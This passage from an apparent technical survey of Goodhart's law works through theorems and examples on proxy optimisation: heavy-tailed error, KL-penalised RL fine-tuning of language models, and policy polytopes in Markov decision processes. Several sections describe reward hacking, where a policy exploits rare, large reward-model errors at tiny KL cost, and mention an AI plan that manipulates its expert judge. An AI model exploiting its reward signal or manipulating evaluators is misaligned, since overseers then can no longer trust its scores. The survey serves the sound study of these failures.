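Kwa and colleagues replaced particular distributions with conditions on the tails. They prove that the average goal of the selected candidates returns to the starting level as the cutoff rises without bound if three things hold:

- The goal has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them alone is almost always responsible. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify.
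- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of the cutoff t. Formally, t^p · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

For two power laws, the last condition is that γ exceeds β by more than 1, which gives the same border as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas.

The first version of the proof, in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to the forum post, divides candidates that pass a high cutoff t into four groups by true value. Candidates with very negative values need an error even larger than t and are too rare to matter. Candidates with values close to t are also too rare, because of the last condition. A middling value combined with a middling error is unlikely when tails are heavy. This leaves a broad band of ordinary values around zero, where the error's tail is so flat that a somewhat better candidate has practically the same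 chance of passing as a somewhat worse one. The selected group therefore looks like the original population.

The opposite result needs a light-tailed error. If an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t as t grows, as it does on a bell curve, and the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, then the average goal among candidates that pass the cutoff rises without bound as the cutoff rises. This holds whatever the shape of the goal's own tail. For any level c, candidates worth more than c + 1 can pass with an error at least one unit smaller than candidates worth less than c need. At a high enough cutoff, the better candidates therefore outnumber the others by any chosen factor, and the average ends up above c.

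Exponential errors meet neither set of conditions, which is consistent with the plateau they produce. Errors that come only in widely spaced sizes also meet neither, and for them the average may never settle.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated the model at finite pressure by picking the highest-scoring of N candidates, for N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials each. The goal had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With bell-curve errors, the goal rose throughout. In all six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then declined, and in five of them it peaked at around 100 or 1,000 candidates. That is 4 to 6 nats of pressure, well within what developers apply. The Lévy errors were so extreme that selection never noticeably improved the goal.

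### Staying close to the original model

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the model where the reward model is accurate. This can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that some policies then get a high proxy reward with hardly any divergence.

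Suppose that an output's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the original model. A modified model behaves the same way, except that one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The original model would give such an answer once in 10¹² times, so the divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. If the change affects only one answer in 100,000 but the error is above a million, the reward rises by as much and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer used to be, and with a heavy tail the rewards of rare answers grow much faster than that logarithm. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

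The other 999 out of 1,000 answers are the same as before, so the model's average usefulness hardly changes. The argument applies to language models in particular because the reward depends only on the finished text, so any shift in how often each text appears corresponds to some way of choosing the words one by one.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the goal is light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy can reach any level of the goal as the penalty on divergence gradually weakens. Some training runs use a fixed budget of divergence instead of a fixed penalty. Kwa and colleagues suspect that with heavy-tailed errors, this returns the goal to its starting level. They argue for this using a simplified model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Once the proxy reward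 is large, the model gains more by making its exploits more severe than by keeping its answers good. This argument makes the return to the starting level plausible but does not prove it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a follow-up post, suggests instead limiting how many times more likely any action can become than it was in the original model. With a limit of ten, an answer that used to appear once in 10¹² times can appear at most once in 10¹¹ times, which is still negligible. The optimiser can then do no better than concentrate on roughly the top-scoring tenth of answers, which keeps the gain from light selection.

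### Why independent error cannot push the goal below its start

Heavy-tailed errors can cancel all the gain from selection, but in this model they cannot push the average knowledge of admitted pupils below the average of all applicants. The appendix proves this by grouping applicants by their error. With a pass mark of 70, for example, applicants who got exactly 12 marks too many pass if they deserve more than 58. Because errors are independent of knowledge, this group knows as much on average as all applicants do. Those in the group who pass know at least as much on average, since the average of the people above a threshold is never lower than the average of the whole group. The same holds for every other error, so the admitted pupils, who are a mixture of such groups, also know at least as much on average as all applicants.

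Another way to put it is that S(m − g), a candidate's chance of passing, never falls as g rises, since a better candidate needs less luck. The gain from selection can be written as

E[G | M > m] − E[G] = Cov(G, S(m − G)) / P(M > m),

and the covariance of a quantity with something that never decreases in it cannot be negative. This holds at every cutoff and for every shape of tail. It also holds for more than averages. For any level one cares about, the share of selected candidates who fall below that level is never larger than in the original population.

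The argument applies to a strict cutoff and to any other method whose probability of picking a candidate never decreases as the candidate's score rises. Two examples are picking the best of n and the theoretically best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output by an exponential function of its reward.

With independent error, the goal can therefore stall or decline from its peak, but it cannot fall below its starting level. If a school, a hospital or an AI system ends up worse off than if nobody had optimised the proxy, unrelated noise cannot be the only cause. The error may be linked to the goal, people may be gaming the measure, or the optimisation may have harmful side effects that the model leaves out, such as teaching time lost to test preparation.

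The starting level determines how reassuring this is. The outcome is tolerable for a school that could otherwise admit pupils by lottery, but much less so for someone choosing among plans written by a very capable AI, if a typical plan from that system is dangerous.

### Is independence believable?

The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which most people who discuss the model find hard to believe. A reviewer who commented on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independence always holds relative to some distribution of candidates, which the post doesn't specify. More importantly, the reviewer argued, people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in unfamiliar circumstances. Smiling faces indicate happy people in the ordinary world, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert's opinion of a research plan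 is good evidence about the plan, until a very capable AI writes one that manipulates the expert. In the reviewer's view, neither failure resembles random noise.

Kwa and Thomas had conceded much of this in the post itself. They expect that ambitious plans will tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and be harder to judge, so that large errors and large true values occur together. Some good plans might instead be easier to judge, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Replying to another comment, they defended independence as a starting point. They argued that some features raise a plan's rating because they make the plan better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. Whatever produces an enormous error, such as tricking the judge into typing a very large number, probably has little to do with the plan's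 merits. They also admitted that the proof was already difficult and that they chose to publish it before generalising it.

This defence is reasonable for the first few steps of optimisation, when errors come from many small, unrelated causes. It is weakest under high optimisation pressure, which is the case the theorems address. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly note that their theorems for independent errors do not apply to recommendation algorithms, where the goal and the error are probably related.

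The 2024 follow-up, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, calls independence "the weakest part of the last post" and no longer assumes it for the result about KL penalties, though the guarantee is weaker. A policy very close to the original model still has about the original level of the goal if the goal is light-tailed, but if the goal is heavy-tailed, its average could fall towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, dependence between them doesn't change the type of outcome as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their example where the goal falls to its minimum, the errors are heavy-tailed.

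## Theory: errors tied to the goal, and proxies that leave something out

When errors are unrelated to the goal, the goal cannot end below its starting level, because a better candidate never has a smaller chance of passing the cutoff. When errors depend on the goal, the covariance between a candidate's true value and their chance of passing can be negative. Worse candidates then tend to pass more often, and the goal ends below its starting level. Suppose that applicants' knowledge follows a bell curve with an average of 50 marks and a standard deviation of 10, and that an exam gives nearly everyone exactly the mark they deserve. But one applicant in 10,000 deserves 20 marks, buys the paper in advance and scores 100. The correlation between score and knowledge is 0.997, and the top 1% of scorers deserve 76 marks on average. If the school admits only those who score more than 95, about one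 applicant in 10,000, nearly all of them have bought the paper. Their average knowledge is 23 marks, compared with 50 if the school had admitted applicants at random.

The goal can also fall below its starting level even when nobody cheats and the proxy contains no error in the ordinary sense. An optimiser can raise the proxy by diverting time, money or attention from something the proxy leaves out.

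### Wild errors among the worst candidates

In the case of the stolen paper, a careful examiner could notice that weak applicants get marks that are too high on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked how bad the outcome could be when the proxy passes that kind of check. In their Theorem 6, the goal is at most 0 and the share of candidates worse than −h is e^(−h), so the goal starts with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At each level of the goal, the error is a fixed negative number half the time and a positive number drawn from a power law the other half. They choose the negative number and the smallest positive error separately for each level, so that the error always has an average of zero and the same variance. The power law's exponent is 5 for the best candidates and approaches 4 as candidates get worse, so the worst candidates' errors have the heaviest tails. El-Mhamdi and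 Hoang prove that the average goal among selected candidates then falls to minus infinity as the cutoff rises.

A candidate at −h passes a high cutoff m with a probability roughly proportional to m^(−3 − 1/(1 + h)). At a cutoff of 1,000, a terrible candidate is up to 1,000 times likelier to pass than a perfect one. But worse candidates are rarer, with a frequency proportional to e^(−h). The product of the two is largest where 1 + h = √(ln m), so the typical selected candidate gets worse as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. The table assumes the error has the same standard deviation as the goal.

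| Cutoff | Share selected | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | −1 |
| 1 | Top 3.5% | −0.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 40,000 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | −1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | −3.5 |

Moderate selection works well, and even when only one candidate in 40,000 passes, the average is only slightly below its starting value. The theorem proves only what can happen. It rules out any guarantee based only on the average and variance of the error, even if someone has checked both at every level of the goal. It does not predict that a school or a company would ever reach −3.5.

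### Linked errors in two families of distributions

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out two cases of dependence in detail. In one, the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution, with averages of zero. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. Above a high cutoff m, the average goal is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The denominator is the variance of the proxy, so it is positive. The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy before any selection. If the two were positively correlated then, the average goal rises without limit and the effect stays benign. If they were negatively correlated, the average goal falls without limit from the first step.

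The numerator is negative only if good candidates tend to have low errors and the error varies more than the goal, since a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that the goal varies more. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average. The correlation between proxy and goal is already −0.35 in an unselected sample, so anyone who had measured both would have known that higher proxy scores went with lower values of the goal. A jointly normal model can't produce a proxy that helps for a while and then does harm.

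Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance between goal and error improves the average goal at a given cutoff. This is right, but it can mislead someone with a fixed number of places to fill. In the school with standard deviations of 10 marks for knowledge and 8 for error, suppose examiners tend to be generous to weak pupils, so knowledge and error have a correlation of −0.5. Pupils who score 30 marks above the average then have, on average, about 21 extra marks of knowledge, instead of 18 when knowledge and error are unrelated. However, the scores are closer together, so fewer pupils score that high. The top 1% of pupils by score average 67 marks of knowledge instead of 71.

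Their other case has a heavy-tailed error. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it can't go below 0. The probability that a candidate of true value g has an error above x is

e^(−g(x^(b−1) − 1)), for x of 1 or more,

where b is now the exponent of a power law. With an exponent of 3, a candidate worth 1 has practically no chance of an error above 5, while a candidate worth 0.01 has a 79 per cent chance. Over all candidates together, the error follows an ordinary power law with exponent b, but its extreme values belong almost entirely to worthless candidates.

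Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average goal tends to 0, the lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). They point out that it falls faster when the exponent is larger, meaning the error has a lighter tail. For an exponent of 3 and a cutoff of 10, their formula gives an average of 0.01, down from 1. But the formula describes the limit, and integrating the distribution directly gives 0.14 at that cutoff. About 1.2 per cent of those who pass are excellent, with true values of 9 or more, and they account for most of the average.

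| Cutoff | Exponent 3: share selected | Exponent 3: average goal | Exponent 5: share selected | Exponent 5: average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 1 | Everyone | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.14 | 1 in 4,400 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 400 | 0.0025 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 1 in 900 | 0.0011 | 1 in 810,000 | 0.000007 |

With an exponent of 3, the goal falls below its starting value when the school admits about the top 3 per cent, which is an ordinary degree of selection. With an exponent of 5, this happens only when it admits about one candidate in 40,000. The lighter tail, with an exponent of 5, is therefore much safer at any pressure people are likely to apply. The order reverses only above a cutoff of about 23, and only if schools are compared at the same cutoff. For either exponent, the average goal in the limit is about equal to the share of candidates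 selected, so two schools that admit the same tiny share do equally badly.

Results for two families of distributions don't establish a general law. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary table lists light-tailed errors as benign for light-tailed goals, but their proof covers only joint normality. The stolen exam paper is a counterexample to the broader reading. No error there exceeds 80 marks, so the errors are light-tailed, and the goal varies far more than the error. Yet strict selection lowers the goal well below its starting value. The outcome depends on which candidates have the large errors, and the tail of the error alone doesn't show that.

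### A recommender that underestimates addiction

One reason to expect a link between error and goal is that an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a small simulation of this effect. Each recommended item is a number, and the user's own taste is 0.2. The user's current taste is the average of that 0.2, counted α times, and every item seen so far. After each item, the user says whether they would like a higher or lower number, and in round t the algorithm moves its recommendation by ω/t in that direction. The user is more satisfied the closer each item is to their current taste.

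The algorithms differ only in their step size ω. The goal is total satisfaction over 100 rounds for a user with α = 5, whose taste the recommendations quickly change. The proxy is the same total for a user with α = 50, whose taste changes ten times more slowly. The designers' only error is therefore about how addictive the content is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random step sizes, across which the goal and the proxy had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the goal had a step size of 0.31 and a goal score of 56,539. The one that scored highest on the proxy had a step size of 0.19. It scored 61,099 on the proxy but 986 on the goal, less than 2 per cent of the highest goal score.

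This is a large loss compared with the best, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not report the average goal over all the algorithms, so we can't tell whether it is also a fall below the start. The scoring rule also exaggerates differences. An exact match in a single round earns 100,000 points, more than any algorithm's total in the whole simulation, while a miss by 0.1 earns about 100. The top scores therefore probably come from near-exact matches in a few rounds, which a small change in the user's behaviour would eliminate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example should not count as compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. It does illustrate their criticism of testing algorithms on fixed sets of past data, since such data do not show how the algorithm will affect its users.

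They also suggest, more speculatively, that large errors in deployed systems will tend to accompany terrible outcomes. A test score usually stays within a modest range, but an algorithm's real effects may include rare disasters. A disaster with an ordinary test score therefore has a huge positive error. However, selection on the proxy favours disasters only if they also get unusually good test scores, and the argument gives no reason to think they do.

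### What a correlation does guarantee

A correlation of 0.8 sounds reassuring, and for light selection it is, however the error depends on the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking in reinforcement learning, contains a lower bound on the true reward that makes this exact. For selection among candidates, it comes to

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

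Both gains are in standard deviations of the original population, and r is the correlation before any optimisation. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution, and for selecting the top share α it equals 1/α − 1. The proxy can be split into a part proportional to the goal and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, all the movement goes into the remainder, which can add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy's gain. The rest must come from the part proportional to the goal.

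Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.8. Selecting the top half raises the average proxy score by 0.80 standard deviations. The remainder, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the goal, can supply at most 0.60 of this. The goal must supply at least the other 0.20, which at this correlation requires it to improve by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Selecting the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but the remainder could supply up to 1.80, so no improvement in the goal is guaranteed. A correlation of 0.99 guarantees an improvement for the top hundredth but not for the top thousandth. Picking one algorithm out of 100,000, as in the recommender simulation, is far outside the range where a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement.

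*Correlated Proxies* proposes training a system to maximise the lower bound instead of the raw proxy, which keeps the true reward from falling below that of the starting policy. However, the system may not improve at all. The paper includes a proof that in some environments no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policy would raise both the proxy and the true reward. The case for the method therefore depends partly on experiments, in which the bound could often be raised.

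### Proxies that compete with the rest of the goal

When the optimiser can act on the world, rather than only choose among candidates whose quality is already fixed, raising the proxy may use up resources that the rest of the goal needs. A commenter named Miguel gave a very simple example in response to *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post on how to build a model in which optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. Someone wants to maximise the sum of two quantities, x and y, subject to x² + y² = 2. Since y is hard to measure, they maximise x instead.

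Suppose they start at x = 0.2 and y = 1.4, where the goal is 1.6. Raising x to 1 lowers y by 0.4, and the goal rises to its maximum of 2. Raising x further to 1.4 lowers y by another 0.8, which brings the goal back to 1.6. The last 0.014 of x uses up the remaining 0.2 of y, and the goal ends at 1.41, below its start. The proxy has no random error here, and x is a real part of what the person wants. The goal falls because the trade-off worsens as x grows. A small increase in x lowers y by about x/y times that amount, which is less than the gain when x is small and far more when y is nearly gone.

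The post's author replied that x would look like a good proxy only if there were some slack, so that the constraint was x² + y² ≤ 2. Starting from x = y = 0.3, one can raise x to 1.38 without changing y, which raises the goal from 0.6 to 1.68. Raising x further forces y down, and the goal again ends at 1.41, but this time that is far above its starting value. Whether the goal ends above or below its starting value therefore depends on the initial slack.

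According to *Constructing Goodhart*, most real organisations start with little room to improve without trade-offs. A nail factory, for example, cares about the number, size and strength of its nails. If a change improves one of these without harming the others, everybody agrees to it and the factory makes it quickly, so the changes that remain involve trade-offs. Economists call this position a Pareto optimum. Rewarding the factory for the number of nails will then reduce their size or strength from the first day, though this may still be an improvement for a while if the factory was too perfectionist and made too few. The effect also depends on what the factory adjusts. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because adding machines affects value only through that number, but it is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, which also affects size.

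Leaving part of the goal out of a proxy doesn't by itself make the true reward fall. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on the rewards used to train language models, treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing component. It shows that the trained policy earns less true reward than it could have if some action is among the best under the training reward and would do better on the missing component than the policy does. The policy may still be much better than the one that training started from. For the true reward to fall below its starting level, some mechanism must reduce the missing component.

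### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of such a mechanism. The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the goal is the person's utility, which rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person can't change the world directly and must act through a robot, whose proxy is based on only some of the attributes. The robot moves the world step by step through possible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy to its highest attainable value, or without limit if there is none. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

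Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the service starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.78 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 17.6. As the robot shifts attention towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, with 5 units of each attribute. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility ended lower than it started whichever two attributes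 they put in the proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could convert a little more of it into something the proxy counts. As they note, this isn't always bad, depending on what the lowest values are and how much the person minds them.

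Their second theorem gives the two conditions needed for the loss to be able to grow arbitrarily large. First, for any given level of utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a bounded region, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough.

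The proof starts from any level of utility, however low. The region of states at least that good is bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot could still raise the proxy by slightly reducing a missing attribute and using what that frees up to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the region, so its utility must be below the chosen level. Since the robot eventually passes every proxy value below the maximum, it will fall below that level of utility whichever route it takes. The converse also holds. If the region is unbounded for some level of utility, there is a proxy and a route to maximising it that keeps returning to states at least that good.

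The region is usually bounded because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The loss can grow without limit if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. For example, if the goal is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), x + y can be at most 0, and the proxy is x, then increasing x eventually forces y down so far that the goal falls without limit.

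| x | y | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

Once x is above 0, further increases in x can add at most 1 to the goal in total, while each unit taken from y lowers the goal by more than the last. Without diminishing returns, raising x at the expense of y can keep improving the goal indefinitely, as it would if the goal were 2x + y under the same constraint.

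In any particular world each attribute has a floor, which limits the loss. If y could not go below −3 in the table, the goal would end at −20.1. "Unbounded" in the theorem means that for any size of loss, there is a floor low enough to allow it. The recommender example can't show an unbounded loss, because it uses a sum of squares, which also rises when an attribute goes far below zero. It shows only that the goal can fall below its starting value.

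The theorem's strongest assumption is probably that a robot at the limit of its resources can always give up some of any attribute to gain more of any other. This fits a fixed budget of money or users' time rather well, but it fits less well when the things people want support each other, as when a company needs satisfied users to earn any revenue. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy fully, and the examples show that the early stages of optimisation may be beneficial.

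### Remedies and their demands

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to the set-up prevent the loss if the goal has diminishing returns and the set of possible states has no dents (formally, a concave utility and a convex constraint).

The simplest change is to make the robot leave every missing attribute as it was. The proxy can then be the person's utility function with those attributes held at their current values, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal. But on the circle, with y fixed and no slack, x can't move either, so the goal can't get worse or better. A robot with several attributes in its proxy can still trade those off against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to be difficult to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things.

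Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may be arbitrarily wasteful, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, because it could destroy a large amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The analysis therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from a missing attribute only to increase something in the proxy. If the proxy then contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy are also gains in the goal. The person can keep the goal improving by choosing a new proxy as the sensitivities change.

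In the table above, this method would reach the optimum. At the start, the sensitivity is 2.7 for x and 0.37 for y, so the person tells the robot to raise x, and stops it at x = y = 0, where the sensitivities are equal. With more attributes, the method can get stuck before the optimum. Suppose there are three attributes, with sensitivities of 3, 3 and 1, and the proxy can include only one. The person wants the robot to take resources from the third, but if the proxy contains the first, the robot may take them from the second instead, so the gain is no longer guaranteed.

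Combining the two remedies solves this. At each step the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Every move then shifts resources from something the person cares less about at the margin to something they care more about. Improvement stops only when all the sensitivities are equal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this state is the best possible.

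These guarantees require the person choosing the proxy to know the current sensitivity of every attribute, including those they left out because they were hard to measure. The recommender's designers would need to know how much community well-being currently matters at the margin, even if they never put it in the proxy. The robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its instructions, and it must not change the world faster than the person can react. A platform that adjusts its ranking every day but surveys its users' well-being once a year would probably fail the last condition.

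## Theory: the geometry of proxy rewards in Markov decision processes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the goal falls once the robot has used up all the slack and can raise the proxy only by reducing things the proxy omits. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In these processes, the limits come from the environment, because an agent that spends more time in one state has less time for others. This mechanism doesn't require the goal to have diminishing returns. It also doesn't depend on the rare, large errors that cause the decline in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, because every quantity is an expected value.

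### Policies as points

Suppose a robot is in a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. It starts in the kitchen, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with this discounting:

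η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A robot that always stays put has a discounted count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for "stay in the kitchen" and 0 for every other action. A robot that goes straight to the hall and stays there has a count of 1 for "leave the kitchen" and 9 for "stay in the hall". One that moves at every step has a count of 5.3 for "leave the kitchen" and 4.7 for "leave the hall". The counts always add up to 10. Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 and can be read as shares of the agent's time.

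To get a policy's expected reward, one multiplies each entry by the reward for that action and adds up the results:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a).

If staying in the kitchen earns 1 point per step, staying in the hall earns 2 and moving earns nothing, the three robots earn 10, 18 and 0. The formula is linear in the occupancy measure, so a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others earns the average of their rewards. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their rewards. A robot that leaves the kitchen with probability one half at each step, and then stays in the hall, earns 17.3 points, while the average of 10 and 18 is 14.

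For any two policies, some policy has the occupancy measure halfway between theirs. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between staying in the kitchen for good and staying in the hall for good. On average it scores 5 for staying in the kitchen, 0.5 for leaving it and 4.5 for staying in the hall. A robot that instead leaves the kitchen with probability 1/11 at each step has exactly the same scores. A single policy can match any mixture of policies in this way, so the set of all occupancy measures is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

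This set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every other policy is a mixture of these by repeatedly removing the largest possible share of a deterministic policy until nothing random remains. The faces come from the rule that no entry can be negative, so a policy lies on a face when it never takes some action in some state.

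The polytope for the house is a triangle, because the robot's choice in the hall makes no difference if it never goes there. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions. Ten states and three actions give 20 dimensions and up to 59,049 corners.

### Rewards as directions

A reward function also assigns one number to each action in each state, so it corresponds to an arrow in the same space. Expected reward rises fastest in the direction of the arrow. Only the part of the arrow that runs along the polytope affects how policies rank, because the rest adds the same amount to every policy. If the owner of the robot adds 5 points to the reward for every action, each policy earns 50 points more and the ranking stays the same. Yet this change turns the arrow for "1 point for staying in the kitchen" by 55 degrees.

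Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both arrows onto the flat space that contains the polytope and measure the angle between the projections. An angle of 0 degrees means the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically, and 180 degrees means they rank them in reverse order. Two rewards drawn at random in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

### Climbing until the path turns

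Steepest ascent changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance in occupancy space. If training starts from a policy that gives every action some chance, such as a random one, the policy's point lies inside the polytope, so the path at first runs straight along the projected proxy. Along this stretch, the goal also rises if it is less than 90 degrees from the proxy.

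Eventually the path hits a face, because the policy has stopped taking some action and the probability of that action cannot fall below zero. The path then continues along the face, in the available direction closest to the proxy's. This direction may be more than 90 degrees from the goal's, in which case the goal falls while the proxy keeps rising.

In a two-dimensional example, not taken from a real Markov decision process, the possible policies fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The proxy is the height y, so it increases in the direction (0, 1). Training starts at (2, 0.5), goes straight up to the sloping side at (2, 1), and then moves along that side to the top corner, (0, 2). The proxy rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

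| Goal | Angle to the proxy | At the start (2, 0.5) | At the boundary (2, 1) | At the end (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 45° | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| x + 2y | 26.6° | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| x + 3y | 18.4° | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| −x + y | 45°, on the other side | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |

The arrow pointing straight out of the sloping side is (1, 2), which is 26.6 degrees from the proxy. A goal that leans right keeps rising along the side if its angle to the proxy is smaller than this critical angle, and falls if it is larger. A goal that leans left keeps rising at any angle up to 90 degrees, because moving left increases it. A goal can therefore fall along that side only if its angle exceeds the critical one, but a larger angle doesn't guarantee a fall.

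The critical angle also depends on the face. If the proxy points almost straight out of a face, even a small mismatch with the goal is enough to make the goal decline. Suppose the goal is x alone and the proxy is 0.9x + 2y, which is 66 degrees away. The top corner has the highest proxy value, 4.0, against 3.6 for the right-hand corner. Optimising this proxy from (1, 0.5) raises the goal from 1 to 1.4 and then lowers it to 0, the lowest value in the triangle. If the proxy is instead 1.1x + 2y, less than 5 degrees from the first, the right-hand corner has the highest proxy value and the goal ends at 4, its highest possible value.

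Karwowski and colleagues found such a jump in a real Markov decision process with two states and two actions. They trained policies on two proxies, and with one of them the goal rose and then fell. The proxy's best policy had moved to a different corner of the polytope. (Their text describes this proxy as the one closer to the goal. Their table of rewards shows that it is the more distant one, since the other proxy is the exact midpoint between it and the goal.)

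### Decline, fall below the start, and stall

For the goal x + y, the run that starts at (2, 0.5) ends below its starting level, at 2 instead of 2.5. A run that starts at (1, 0.5) rises from 1.5 to 2.5 at the boundary point (1, 1.5), then falls to 2, so it ends above its starting level. Both runs decline from their peak and finish at the same corner, where the goal is 2. The goal therefore ends below its starting level whenever it starts above 2, which is true of exactly half of the triangle's area. The guarantee for independent errors does not apply here because the proxy minus the goal is −x, which depends on the policy just as the goal does.

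A stall is a special case in this geometry. The goal x + 2y stays at 4 along the sloping side only because its arrow is at a right angle to that side. A goal of x + 2.1y would rise slightly along it, and x + 1.9y would fall slightly. If rewards are drawn at random, a right angle has probability zero, whereas in the selection models every exponential error produces a plateau when the goal is bounded. Real rewards aren't random, though, and their design can produce an exact stall. If a proxy rewards a cleaning robot for clean floors and smooth driving, and its owner cares only about the floors, the robot may reach a point where only its driving can still improve.

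Karwowski and colleagues also explain why more optimisation makes a decline in the goal more likely. They prove that, under steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. Each turn therefore takes the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes later steps more likely to work against the goal.

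That is only a tendency, because in three or more dimensions the goal can recover after falling. For example, if the proxy is the third coordinate, the path can go straight up, then in the direction (−2, 0, 1) along one face, then in the direction (−2, −2, 1) along the edge where that face meets another. For each unit of proxy gained, a goal with the arrow (1, −1, 1) then rises by 1 on the first segment, falls by 1 on the second and rises by 1 on the third.

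### When to stop

Someone who trains a policy usually doesn't know the goal's arrow, but may have a limit on how far it can be from the proxy. Call this largest possible angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a step from policy A to policy B. Some goal within θ of the proxy is worse off after the step exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖M R₁‖.

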